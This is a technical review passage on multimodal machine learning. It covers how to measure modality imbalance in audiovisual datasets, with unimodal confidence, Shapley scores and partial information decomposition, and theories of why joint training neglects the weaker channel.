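The average unimodal confidence may still be useful as a partial forecast of modality imbalance, although Xia and colleagues use it to measure the bias in a dataset. If a joint network tends to rely on whichever channel it learns first, the speed of learning helps to predict which channel that will be.

The omitted variability measure would flag this clip, since the standard deviation is 0.41 for the visual probabilities and zero for the audio probabilities. A researcher could also report the confidence at the last epoch beside the average and examine the clips for which the two give different results. Neither requires extra training because the probabilities are already available.

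Early stopping can also distort the average. Suppose the audio model gives a clip probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 over three epochs, then starts to overfit, so its training stops. The visual model gives the same probabilities over its first three epochs, but it trains for three more and stays at 0.8. The averages are 0.53 for audio and 0.67 for visual. Both models learned the clip equally fast and equally well, and it is visual-preferred only because the visual average includes more late epochs.

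Xia and colleagues had reason to stop training early, because a network that trains long enough can memorise its training labels, including wrong ones, and then nearly every clip has high confidence in both channels. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the measures from a shortened run correlated well with those from a full one, which suggests that the exact stopping point matters little when comparing examples within a single model. Their result doesn't cover comparisons between two models that stop at different times. A simple precaution is to repeat the averaging with the same number of epochs for both channels and count how many clips change subsets.

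*Dynamic Alignment and Calibration for Multimodal Learning* (2026) defines the confidence of each modality as the mean probability of the true label over several randomised predictions at the same stage of training. This keeps the early epochs out of the average, but a modality that learns slowly will still score low if it is measured too soon.

The two kinds of average are not interchangeable. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared confidence averaged over epochs with confidence averaged over predictions made with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The correlation was only about 0.45 on WinoGrande's development set. Some of the disagreement may come from the training data, because only the model used for the epoch average had trained on the development examples.

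### When confidence is a poor guide to accuracy

The split also assumes that a probability of 0.7 means the same thing from both models. A model is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence in its chosen class is 0.7. An overconfident model is right less often than that, and an underconfident one more often.

Huang, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Confidence Falls Short*, found that calibration differs between channels on CREMA-D, the dataset of acted emotions. The audio model was too confident on clips it got wrong, and the video model was not confident enough on clips it got right. To find out why, they compared the direction of weight changes that reduces each network's loss with the direction that makes its predictions more certain. The two directions were fairly similar for audio, so learning the task also increased certainty, but they were almost unrelated for video.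 The same difference appeared on Kinetics-Sound, and also when each network was trained alone, so separate training doesn't remove it from a unimodal score.

An underconfident video model lowers the visual score of clips that it classifies correctly, which moves some of them toward the audio side of the grid. An overconfident audio model raises the probability of the true label when it is right and lowers it when it is wrong, because more of the probability goes to other classes. Some of the gap between the visual and audio scores can also reflect the clips themselves, since a well-calibrated visual model should be less certain when the frames are ambiguous.

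*Latent Distribution Decoupling* (2025) lists temperature scaling and histogram binning among the standard ways to correct calibration. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by a constant before applying softmax, using the constant that gives the best probabilities on held-out data. The earlier scores of 3, 1 and 0 gave "dog barking" a confidence of 0.84. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.63, while the order of the classes stays the same. For the split, each channel would need its own temperature, and strictly a new one at every epoch. One constant per model can correct general overconfidence, but not errors that affect only some kinds of clip.

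### Another encoder, another run

According to the grid, Kinetics-Sound is biased towards sound, even though its annotators labelled the clips with the soundtrack off. The most likely reason is that the visual model is a small network that receives only a few still frames. It has no direct access to movement, and many of the dataset's actions are easier to recognise in motion. A video network, or one pretrained on millions of images, might well do better than the audio model, just as most general-purpose models did better with vision on VGGSounder.

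Xia and colleagues checked for this by measuring Kinetics-Sound again with different visual networks. The overall distribution remained stable, and sound dominated each time. This supports the result for the dataset as a whole, for the networks they tried. It is weaker evidence about individual clips, since many could swap positions without changing the distribution. Swayamdipta and colleagues saw a similar pattern with text, where maps from different models had similar shapes but a given example could fall in different regions.

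Two runs of the same network also disagree, because they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, measured this by training the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. They calculated several difficulty scores, averaged each over five runs, and split the pictures into an easier and a harder half. When they repeated this with another five runs, between 5% and 20% of the pictures changed halves, depending on the score. The scores of harder examples generally varied more from run to run. In an audiovisual dataset, this variation would mostly affect the weaker modality, where more of the clips are hard.

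The discrepancy is the difference between two such scores, so it is noisier than either. If the two confidences vary independently between runs, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the discrepancy has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the errors also follow a bell curve, a clip with a true discrepancy of 0.05 will be put in the wrong subset in about one run out of four, while a clip with a true discrepancy of 0.4 almost never will. A threshold therefore removes most of the clips whose classification depends on chance, but leaves a smaller subset.

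Averaging over more runs would help, but five runs per channel means training ten models on the full dataset. It also wouldn't remove the effect of the choice of network. Kwok and colleagues found that changing the architecture shifted the difficulty of many examples by more than random variation could explain. A researcher would therefore have to repeat the measurement with several kinds of encoder and trust only the clips whose measured bias favors the same channel each time.

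### How test clips get a score

The formula for unimodal confidence applies to training data, since it tracks a model through its training, but Xia and colleagues use it to split test sets. They explain how a test clip gets its score in their discussion of limitations rather than in their method section. They train on the training and test sets together so that the estimates are consistent.

Training the scoring models on the test clips as well puts all clips on the same scale, and Swayamdipta and colleagues did the same when they scored the development sets of SNLI and WinoGrande. However, the models have then seen the labels of the test clips and can memorise them. If a clip labelled "dog barking" shows a slideshow of a car, a visual model can't infer the label from the car, but it can memorise that this slideshow goes with "dog barking". Its confidence will then rise even though nothing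 in the frames suggests a dog. Early stopping limits such memorisation but doesn't rule it out.

The fix is to score each clip with a model that has not trained on it. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that one can calculate confidence and variability on held-out examples after every epoch, so scoring a test set requires no extra training run. To score the training clips, one could divide them into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every clip has a score, which takes five runs per channel. It still matters when training stops, because overfitting lowers held-out confidence early. On SNLI, the models became less certain of the correct labels well before their accuracy fell.

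VGG-Sound's test clips can also be checked without an encoder, using the human marks for audible and visible labels in VGGSounder. One could count how many visual-preferred clips have a label that people marked as visible. Some mismatches would be legitimate. Zverev and colleagues describe wind noise as audible and never visible, but a visual model may still be confident in that class when the frames show bent trees on a beach.

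## What do other measures of each channel's contribution show?

Unimodal confidence is meant to describe a dataset, so it uses models that are each trained on a single channel. Most alternatives measure how much each channel contributes to the predictions of a trained joint model. The two approaches can give different results for the same clip. If a dog barks in full view, a visual model trained alone may easily identify the event, while a joint model that relies on sound may have learned nothing useful from the frames.

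### Shapley values for a single clip

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's payoff among its players. Each player's share is the average increase in the payoff when that player joins, taken over all possible joining orders. *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) treats the channels of one clip as the players. If a trained joint model predicts correctly from a set of channels, the payoff is the number of channels in the set, and otherwise it is zero.

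With sound and vision there are only two orders. If $w$ is the worth of the prediction from a set of channels, the audio score is

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[w(a,v) - w(v)\big]$$

Suppose the model is right from the sound alone, wrong from the frames alone and right with both, so the worths are 1 for sound, 0 for frames and 2 for both. Sound adds 1 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, an average of 1.5. The frames add 0 if they join first and 1 if they join second, an average of 0.5.

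| Sound alone | Frames alone | Both together | Score (audio, visual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Right | Right | Right | (1, 1) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | (1, 1) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Right | Right | Wrong | (0, 0) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | (0, 0) |

A clip in which either channel is enough gets the same score, (1, 1), as a clip that needs both. Subtracting one channel's score from the other's shows why: $\phi_a - \phi_v = w(a) - w(v)$. The joint prediction affects the total of the two scores but not the difference between them. A simple remedy is to report the right-or-wrong results for each channel alone and for both together beside the score, since the calculation already needs all three.

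The 0.5 for the frames in the top row is also odd, because the model was already right without them. The score is above 0 only because a correct answer from two channels is worth more than a correct answer from one. If every correct answer were worth 1, the scores would be (1, 0). As it is, a visual encoder that contributes nothing can score 0.5 on many clips, though Wei and colleagues still count it as low-contributing because its score is below 1.

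A score of (0.5, −0.5) means that adding the frames turned a right answer into a wrong one, which could happen if a cat walks past while the dog barks off screen. This violates an assumption in the paper's theoretical argument, that adding a modality never lowers the payoff. Wei and colleagues say the assumption holds in most cases. The violation has a limited effect on the argument because they apply it to clips that the joint model gets right, where adding either of two channels can't lower the payoff. But their dataset averages cover all training clips, including any with negative scores.

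On Kinetics-Sound, those averages show that vision contributed less than sound. This agrees with the result from unimodal confidence, but both studies used ResNet-18, so a weakness of that network could have affected both results. The scores varied between clips of the same class. Sound scored higher for a motorcycling clip in which the motorcycle was hard to see, and vision scored higher for one with a clearly visible wheel.

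A low score doesn't show whether the clip or the training is responsible. Wei and colleagues point out that vision is naturally more informative than sound for a clip of somebody drawing a picture, so a low audio score there may be appropriate. They still use the scores to decide which inputs a model should be trained on more often.

### What replaces the missing channel

Wei and colleagues replace the soundtrack with zeros to get a prediction "from the frames alone". The network still processes those zeros, and they may affect its prediction. If the developers have shifted the inputs to average zero, an all-zero picture is a flat picture of average brightness, and an all-zero spectrogram is a steady, featureless noise.

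Suppose the frames of the dog clip add 2 to the score for "dog barking" and 1 to the score for "cat meowing", while the zeroed soundtrack adds 0 to "dog barking" and 1.5 to "cat meowing". The model then answers "cat meowing", by 2.5 to 2. If the model is right from the sound alone and from both channels together, the clip's score changes from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), even though the frames added more to the correct class.

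Ordinary joint training never zeroes a channel, but the method that Wei and colleagues propose zeroes one channel while training the model on the other. A higher visual score after that training may therefore partly reflect the model's exposure to zeroed inputs.

The perceptual score, an earlier measure that *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) compares with its own, replaces the missing channel with one from a random other clip. The borrowed soundtrack is realistic, but it may contain a wrong sound, such as a meowing cat, and then the test measures how easily that sound misleads the model. Another alternative is to train a separate model for each set of channels. This needs no replacement, but the results no longer describe the original joint model.

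### Shapley values for a whole dataset

Hu and colleagues apply the same idea to accuracy. Let $A(a,v)$ be a joint model's accuracy with both channels, $A(a)$ and $A(v)$ its accuracy when zeros replace the other one, and $A_0$ the accuracy of always guessing the commonest class. Sound's contribution is

$$S_a = \frac{\big[A(a,v) - A(v)\big] + \big[A(a) - A_0\big]}{2\,A(a,v)}$$

They use the most common class for $A_0$ because a model that receives only zeros always gives the same answer, and that answer can depend on accidents such as the random starting weights. This choice matters when the classes are uneven. On CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of opinion videos, always guessing "positive" is right 71% of the time. A late-fusion model of speech and transcripts reached 80.7%, so the two channels together added fewer than 10 points. Text received a score of 11.9% and audio 0.04%. Both scores look low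 for a fairly accurate model, but the gap between them shows that the model made almost no use of the voice.

A separate score measures cooperation between the channels:

$$C = A(a,v) - A(a) - A(v) + A_0$$

If guessing is almost never right, a perfect model has a $C$ close to +1 when every clip needs both channels, and close to −1 when either channel alone is enough for every clip. The score for single clips doesn't distinguish these cases. However, a test set with half of each kind would give a $C$ of about zero, the same as a test set where sound is enough for every clip and the other channel doesn't help.

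The clearest evidence that these scores describe models comes from SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. Hu and colleagues treated the two sentences as separate modalities and trained several networks on the same data. A late-fusion network had an accuracy of 69.8% and a cooperation score of 10.6. A network that combined the sentences at every layer had an accuracy of 84.9% and a cooperation score of 51.0. The task required both sentences, but the late-fusion network mostly failed to combine them.

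### Adding a margin of uncertainty

A Shapley score is normally a single number with no indication of how reliable it is. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) add a range to the score in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*. They split the data in half and use one half to train a separate model for every possible set of modalities. A set's value is how much it reduces the prediction loss compared with a model that has no input. With logarithmic loss, a single channel's value equals its PVI, apart from the unit.

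They then calculate Shapley values for the examples in the other half and learn how high and low these values tend to be for different kinds of input. Conformal inference, which uses held-out examples to set the width of a range, turns this into an interval that should contain a new example's Shapley value with a chosen probability, apart from a correction for the smoothing in the method.

Calculating a Shapley value requires the true label, so the interval is mainly useful when the label is unknown. For a labelled clip, one can compute the value directly. The interval is also based on models that Chandy and colleagues trained only once, so it doesn't show how much the value would change with new random starting weights.

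This method comes closer to describing the data because it trains separate models, but the number of models doubles with each added modality. Two channels require only three models, plus the baseline without input. Chandy and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with ten modalities, on handwritten digits cut into nine patches, and on records of 557 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease. The centre patch of the digits was the most valuable on average, but when the method was limited to one patch per image, it selected a different one for a fair number of images. None of the tests used sound and video.

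### Dividing the information itself

Partial information decomposition deals directly with the two kinds of clip that both score (1, 1), because it measures redundancy and synergy separately. If $I$ is the information that an input gives about the label, the redundant ($R$), unique ($U_a$ and $U_v$) and synergistic ($S$) amounts must satisfy

$$I(a,v) = R + U_a + U_v + S, \qquad I(a) = R + U_a, \qquad I(v) = R + U_v$$

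As Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, these three equations have four unknowns, so solving them requires a further definition. A toy dataset shows how much that definition matters. For each clip, it records whether a dog is audible and whether one is visible.

| Rule for the label | Information in sound, vision, both (bits) | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
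|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: the facts always agree, and the label repeats them | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND: "yes" if the dog is both audible and visible | 0.311, 0.311, 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| XOR: "yes" if exactly one of the two is true | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND and XOR rows, the two facts are independent coin flips. The AND values follow the definition that Liang and colleagues use, which keeps each channel's relation to the label but allows different pairings of sound and picture. Of four typical AND clips, three are labelled "no", one with only an audible dog, one with only a visible dog and one with neither. Swapping the soundtracks of the first two gives one clip with a dog both heard and seen and one with neither, and their labels stay "no". Sound and vision now agree in all four clips, so the second channel adds nothing to the first, and the total information about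 the label falls from 0.811 to 0.311 bits. The lost 0.5 bits depended on the original pairing, and the definition counts them as synergy.

Other researchers divide the information in AND differently. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that independent inputs can't have redundant information, which leaves 0.311 bits unique to each input and 0.189 bits of synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) accepts the 0.311 redundant bits but attributes them to the rule that an absent dog in either channel is enough to make the label "no". *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) calculates a redundancy of 0.123 bits under another definition. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus on which is best.

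For real clips, redundancy and synergy have to be estimated, and the estimates can be inaccurate. Liang and colleagues tested their two estimators on synthetic data whose labels depended only on shared information. The true redundancy was 0.58 bits, but the estimates were 0.16 and 0.29. The estimators generally identified the main type of interaction, so their rankings are more reliable than their amounts. Small positive values mean little, because *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) found that the definition Liang and colleagues use gave both redundancy and synergy for at least 91% of randomly generated distributions.

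Liang and colleagues regard these interactions as properties of data that exist before any model is trained. But they found that describing the same points by angle and distance, instead of by x and y coordinates, completely changed the division without changing the total. An encoder usually supplies the description of a video, so the choice of encoder can affect the result here too.

The same method can describe a model if the model's predictions replace the true labels. Liang and colleagues did this for ten types of model and found that synergy was the hardest interaction for the models to capture.

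A check that needs less computation is to count the samples that a joint model gets right and both unimodal models get wrong. On CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, Yang and colleagues found that 7.5% of samples met this condition under ordinary joint training. Liang and colleagues had estimated that 83% of the information in CLEVR is synergistic. The two figures measure different things, and lucky guesses probably explain much of the gap. Combining the unimodal predictions alone gave 58% accuracy, so many questions that need both inputs are not counted because a unimodal model happened to answer them correctly.

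### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Which channel lets a given kind of network learn this clip's label? | Unimodal confidence | The data, for that kind of network |
| Which channel can this joint model use for this clip? | Shapley score for the clip, with the three predictions | One trained model |
| How much does the model's accuracy depend on each channel? | Dataset-level Shapley and cooperation scores | One trained model |
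| How valuable is a channel likely to be for an unlabelled example? | Conformal Shapley interval | A set of separately trained models |
| Is the information duplicated, unique or only in the combination? | Information decomposition | The data with true labels, or a model with predicted labels |

To find out whether joint training has left the frames underused, a researcher needs to test both the joint model and a separately trained visual model. Suppose the visual model recognises the barking dog on held-out clips, but the joint model fails on the same clips when zeros replace the sound. The frames contain enough information, so either the joint model hasn't learned to use it or the zeros are disrupting its predictions. Repeating the test with soundtracks from several other clips would help to distinguish these explanations. If the visual model also fails, the joint model's failure isn't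 evidence of underuse, because the frames may not show the dog clearly enough for that kind of network.

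## Why does joint training neglect the weaker channel?

A visual encoder trained jointly with audio can learn less than one trained alone on the same frames and labels, because the two receive different error signals. In late fusion, the jointly trained encoder's error signal shrinks as soon as the soundtrack begins to predict the label.

### One error for two encoders

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, derived this effect for a common form of late fusion, which lays the two sets of features end to end in front of one linear classifier. The classifier's weights then split into an audio block $W^a$ and a visual block $W^v$, so the class scores, or logits, are a sum:

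$$f(x) = W^a \varphi^a(x^a) + W^v \varphi^v(x^v) + b$$

Here $\varphi^a$ and $\varphi^v$ are the encoders, and $b$ is a constant for each class. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how strongly it affects the loss. For the visual encoder's weights $\theta^v$ and a single clip, this gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta^v} = \sum_c (p_c - t_c)\, \frac{\partial (W^v \varphi^v)_c}{\partial \theta^v}$$

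where $p_c$ is the joint model's probability for class $c$, and the target $t_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The last factor depends only on the frames and the visual weights. The soundtrack affects the gradient only through the error, $p_c - t_c$, and the audio encoder receives exactly the same error.

Suppose there are ten classes, and at this point in training the frames of the dog clip add 1.35 to the score for "dog barking" and nothing to the other nine. A visual-only model with these scores would give the true label a probability of 0.30, leaving an error of 0.70. In the joint network, the soundtrack adds another 3.79 to the same score, which raises the probability to 0.95 and reduces the error to 0.05. The joint network's error is a fourteenth of the visual-only model's, even though the visual features are no better.

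We can apply the same arithmetic to a whole dataset. Suppose the frames alone would leave an error of 0.70 on each of 100 clips, or 70 in total. If sound reduces the error to 0.05 on 90 of them and doesn't help with the other 10, the total is 4.5 + 7 = 11.5. About 60% of the remaining error comes from those 10 clips, where vision could help most. But the visual encoder now has to learn what a dog looks like mainly from those 10, and a large network may memorise them instead. Many of the other 90 may show a dog in full view, yet they contribute little to the encoder's training.

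Vision wouldn't necessarily learn six times more slowly with these invented totals, because gradients from different clips can cancel, and some optimisers, such as Adam, rescale each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which offsets a uniform reduction. On VGG-Sound, Peng and colleagues tested the encoders by freezing them after joint training and fitting a new classifier to each. Both encoders did worse than ones trained alone, and vision dropped more, although the joint network had the best overall accuracy. The drop for audio also fits the derivation, because the audio encoder can't learn from error that vision has already removed.

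The effect can occur even with a single modality. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network learned to use only horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Once it could classify examples using the feature it learned quickly, those examples produced too little gradient for it to learn another. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) derives the multimodal version for text and images with a squared-error loss, where the image encoder's gradient vanishes even if its features are still poor.

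*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) calls the problem a structural consequence of training under a shared objective, which is a little too strong. The error of a visual model trained on its own also shrinks as it learns, and a weak signal can still train an encoder if training lasts long enough. The derivation explains why one channel's progress slows the other's, but not which channel gets ahead or why the other never catches up.

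### Modality competition

Huang and colleagues address both questions with artificial data simple enough for a proof. Each modality $r$, which is 1 or 2, produces an input

$$X^r = M^r z^r + \xi^r$$

Each column of $M^r$ is the pattern for one of $K$ classes. The list $z^r$ gives the strength of each pattern in the sample, and most of its entries are zero. The term $\xi^r$ is noise. In a "sufficient" sample, the pattern of the true class is the strongest. In an "insufficient" sample, it is weak, and patterns from other classes can hide it, as traffic can drown out a bark. A fraction $\mu_r$ of the samples is insufficient in modality $r$.

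The network is a small late-fusion model with one layer of neurons per encoder and a fixed classifier that adds up their outputs. For a sufficiently large $K$, the main results hold with high probability:

- **One modality (Theorem 5.1).** A unimodal network fits all its training samples and has a test error of about $\mu_r$. It fails essentially only on insufficient samples.
- **Joint training (Theorem 5.2).** The joint network also fits all its training samples, but one encoder learns poorly. Modality 1 wins with probability $p_1$ and modality 2 with probability $p_2$, where $p_1 + p_2$ is close to 1. The losing encoder, tested alone, has an error of at least $1/K$.
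- **The comparison (Corollary 5.3).** The joint network's test error is about $p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$, which is no better than the smaller of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$.

The joint network fails on clips where the winning channel is insufficient, because the losing encoder hasn't learned features that could have helped. If sound wins, the network misclassifies a clip with a faint bark and a clearly visible dog, even though a separate visual model would classify it correctly. Suppose sound is insufficient for 5% of clips and vision for 20%, and sound wins with a probability of 0.8. The formula gives an error of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, compared with 5% for an audio model alone. If both encoders had learned their patterns, and insufficient sound and insufficient vision occurred independently, only 1% of clips would be insufficient in both channels.

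The theorem guarantees only that the losing encoder's error is at least $1/K$, which is the error of a model that fails on one of $K$ equally common classes and gets the rest right. Huang and colleagues describe this as almost random guessing, but guessing among those classes would have a much higher error of $1 - 1/K$. The bound is large only compared with $\mu_r$, which the theory assumes to be very small, although the actual error can be higher than the bound.

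The winner emerges early. Training starts from small random weights, so each encoder has some neuron that happens to point slightly toward the pattern for "dog barking". This alignment, $\Gamma$, grows roughly as

$$\Gamma \leftarrow \Gamma + \eta A\, \Gamma^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is a factor of roughly constant size, and $q$ comes from the neurons' activation function. With $q = 3$, growth is proportional to the square of the alignment, so a small lead widens quickly. If two alignments start at 0.010 and 0.009 and grow under the same conditions, the second is still only about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. The winning encoder then reduces the shared error, and the losing one makes little progress for the rest of training.

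The data also affect which modality wins a class. The winner is the modality with the larger product of starting alignment and $d^{1/(q-2)}$, where $d$ increases with the strength of the class's pattern in that modality. For $q = 3$, making the pattern 1.2 times as strong multiplies this product by about 1.7. Random initialisation can still let the modality with the weaker signal win, but each class is decided separately, so if only chance mattered, each modality would win about half of the classes. For sound to win most of VGG-Sound's 309 classes under this theory, the audio signal would have to be stronger.

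The researchers' experiment with product images and text is consistent with the two encoders competing class by class. After joint training, the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero on some classes, such as "fabric", that an image model trained alone could partly recognise. The text encoder had similar drops in accuracy on other classes.

The proof doesn't apply to networks of realistic size. In the version with specific exponents, an insufficient sample has a true-class strength of about $K^{-0.05}$, while the competing patterns have a strength of one over some power of $\log K$. Even if that power is 1 and all constants are ignored, the true pattern is weaker than the others only when there are more than about $10^{39}$ classes. The results also cover other settings, but they describe very large $K$ and don't predict what happens with 309 classes.

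### How long one channel waits for the other

Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, calculated when a network learns each channel. They could do so because their networks are linear, which means that the layers only multiply and add. The prediction is

$$\hat{y} = W_A x_A + W_B x_B$$

where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the combined weights of all the layers between each input and the output. The researchers trained these networks with a squared-error loss from small random weights.

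In a two-layer late-fusion network, each combined weight is a product of two small weights, and the gradient of each is proportional to the other, so the product grows slowly at first and then quickly. The channel with the stronger relation to the target, here A, completes this growth first. The network reaches a plateau where $W_A$ fits the target as well as channel A alone allows, while $W_B$ is still close to zero. This is the unimodal phase, and it ends when the network learns B.

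Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the times at which the network learns the two channels. If each channel is a single number with an average of zero, the ratio is

$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} = 1 + \frac{c_A - c_B}{\left| c_B - c_A\, c_{AB} / c_{AA} \right|}$$

Here $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the covariances of the channels with the target, both positive, $c_{AB}$ is their covariance with each other, and $c_{AA}$ is the variance of A. The denominator is the part of B's covariance with the target that A doesn't account for. Suppose the target is $x_A + x_B$, and A has a standard deviation of 2 and B of 1. If the channels are uncorrelated, learning B takes 4 times as long as learning A. With a correlation of 0.5 it takes 5 times as long, and with 0.9 about 17 times. If the correlation is perfect, the network never learns B.

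Redundancy therefore lengthens the unimodal phase, during which the network also uses A as a substitute for part of B. With a correlation of 0.5 in the same example, $W_A$ rises to 1.25 during the plateau and returns to its correct value of 1 only after the network has learned B. For audiovisual data, this would mean that clips in which sound and picture agree both delay the learning of vision and make it less necessary.

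In late fusion, the ratio of the two learning times doesn't depend on the size of the initial weights, $u_0$, but both times are proportional to $\ln(1/u_0)$, so starting at 0.01 instead of 0.1 doubles both. Adding layers to both branches slows both channels equally, so it doesn't change the ratio either. Fusing the channels earlier in the network lowers the ratio, because learning A then also strengthens the shared layers that B needs. With fusion in the first layer, the network learns both almost at once.

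Zhang and colleagues found the same trend in nonlinear networks that received two images of a digit, one of which could be noisy. They measured how long each channel took to reach 50% accuracy on its own. In five-layer fully connected networks, the slower channel took 1.3 times as long as the faster one with fusion in the first layer and 6.4 times as long with fusion in the last. In convolutional networks, the ratio rose from 1.04 to 2.5. But late fusion was more reliable when the target combined a linear input with an XOR of two others. Late-fusion networks always learned this task, while early-fusion networks sometimes used only the linear input.

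The network can learn the less useful channel first. Suppose the target is $x_A + 3x_B$, the channels are uncorrelated, and their variances are 4 and 1. Their covariances with the target are 4 and 3, so the network learns A first. But A accounts for only 4 of the 13 units of variance in the target, and B for the other 9. Zhang and colleagues call this a "superficial modality preference". The units of measurement also matter in their networks, because doubling a channel's values doubles its covariance with the target without adding information. Normalisation, which is common in practical networks, should reduce this effect.

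When data are scarce, the delay in learning the weaker channel can become permanent. In one simulation, each channel had 50 dimensions. With 700 training examples, the late-fusion network eventually learned both channels and did better than a unimodal one. With 70 examples, it began to overfit channel A during the plateau, so its error on new data rose before it had learned channel B. A developer who stops training when this error is lowest gets a model that has learned only channel A. If training continues, the model learns both channels but has overfitted A, and it can do worse than a unimodal network.

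### The greedy learner hypothesis

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues studied larger convolutional networks in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (2022). They hypothesized, but did not prove, that a multimodal network comes to rely on the modality it learns from fastest and does not go on to learn the others. Their networks have one branch per modality, and modules at several layers pass information between the branches. Each branch makes its own prediction and has its own loss.

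To measure how much one modality adds to another, the researchers cut the exchange between branches and replaced the missing information with its average over the training set. The conditional utilization rate of modality $m_1$ given $m_0$ is

$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A(f_0) - A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}$$

where $A(f_0)$ is the accuracy of the $m_0$ branch with information from $m_1$, and $A(f_0')$ is its accuracy without it. If the accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, for example, the rate is 0.25.

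In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the rate was 0.63 for depth given colour and 0.01 for colour given depth. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost almost nothing without colour. The 0.01 could mean only that colour adds little to depth. The 0.63 is better evidence of neglect, since the colour branch had its own input and its own loss but still depended on the depth branch. Confirming that it had learned less than the colour video allowed would require comparing it with a separately trained colour model.

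Wu and colleagues also trained networks on two copies of the same input, with various learning rates and random starting weights. Many were still strongly imbalanced, but the favoured copy varied, so the difference between the two utilization rates averaged about zero. With two different modalities, the average difference was about 0.4 for gestures, 0.3 for coloured and grey digits, and 0.1 for front and rear views of 3D objects. Chance can produce an imbalance by itself, and differences between the modalities make it more likely to favour a particular one. When the inputs are copies, the imbalance does no harm as long as both copies are intact.

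The channel that a network learns fastest can be the less reliable one at test time. In the digit experiment, the colour of one image was strongly related to the digit in training but not in the test. The joint network reached only 45% accuracy, against 99% for a network that received only the grey image. In an experiment with the 3D objects, a stronger penalty on weight size increased the imbalance. Such a penalty may make a network less likely to maintain a second way to reach an answer it can already get from one input.

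### What decides the winner

| Account | Networks | What decides the winner | Why the other channel stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Small late-fusion networks, in the limit of many classes | Random initialisation and signal strength, separately for each class | The winner reduces the shared error |
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear networks, with tests on small nonlinear ones | Each channel's covariance with the target | Overfitting or early stopping, when data are scarce |
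| Wu and colleagues | Convolutional networks with exchange between branches | Learning speed | The network does not continue to learn it |

Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, divide earlier theories into those that explain dominance by competition and those that explain it by data statistics. These explanations overlap. Signal strength is part of the competition in Huang and colleagues' theory, and data statistics determine the learning speed in the linear theory. Differences in learning speed are then the immediate cause of dominance, and they arise partly from the data. The experiment with identical inputs shows that random variation between runs also contributes to them.

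None of the proofs covers a ResNet-18 trained on real video clips. The formula for the length of the unimodal phase also assumes small initial weights, so it doesn't describe a network with pretrained encoders. The experiments with larger networks support the general pattern of one channel getting ahead, but they can't confirm the formulas.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Plug, Play, and Fortify*, suggest a more specific reason why networks learn some inputs faster. Networks tend to learn smooth, low-frequency patterns first, so they expect networks to favour modalities rich in such patterns. They tested this on colour, depth and infrared images of faces, using a score that compares low with high frequencies. Colour had the lowest score, and the joint model also fell furthest behind a unimodal one on colour, by 11 percentage points. But the joint model fell behind by about 2 points on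 both depth and infrared, even though depth's score was more than 20 times that of infrared. Three modalities from one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Starting conditions, noise and optimisers

Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, extend Huang and colleagues' theory to encoders that train separately before joint training. They combine the alignment of an encoder's weights and the signal strength of its data into one number, its competitive strength. If one modality's competitive strength exceeds the other's by more than a certain factor when joint training begins, it suppresses the other. Training the weaker encoder separately first can remove the gap, but too little training leaves the competition in place and too much reverses which modality is suppressed. In their model, the test error is at least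 of order $1/K$ with competition and at most of order $1/K^2$ without it.

On CREMA-D, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 81.3% when the researchers extended the visual encoder's separate training from 1 epoch to 100 and kept the audio encoder's at 5. The extra training also improved the visual encoder itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from less competition.

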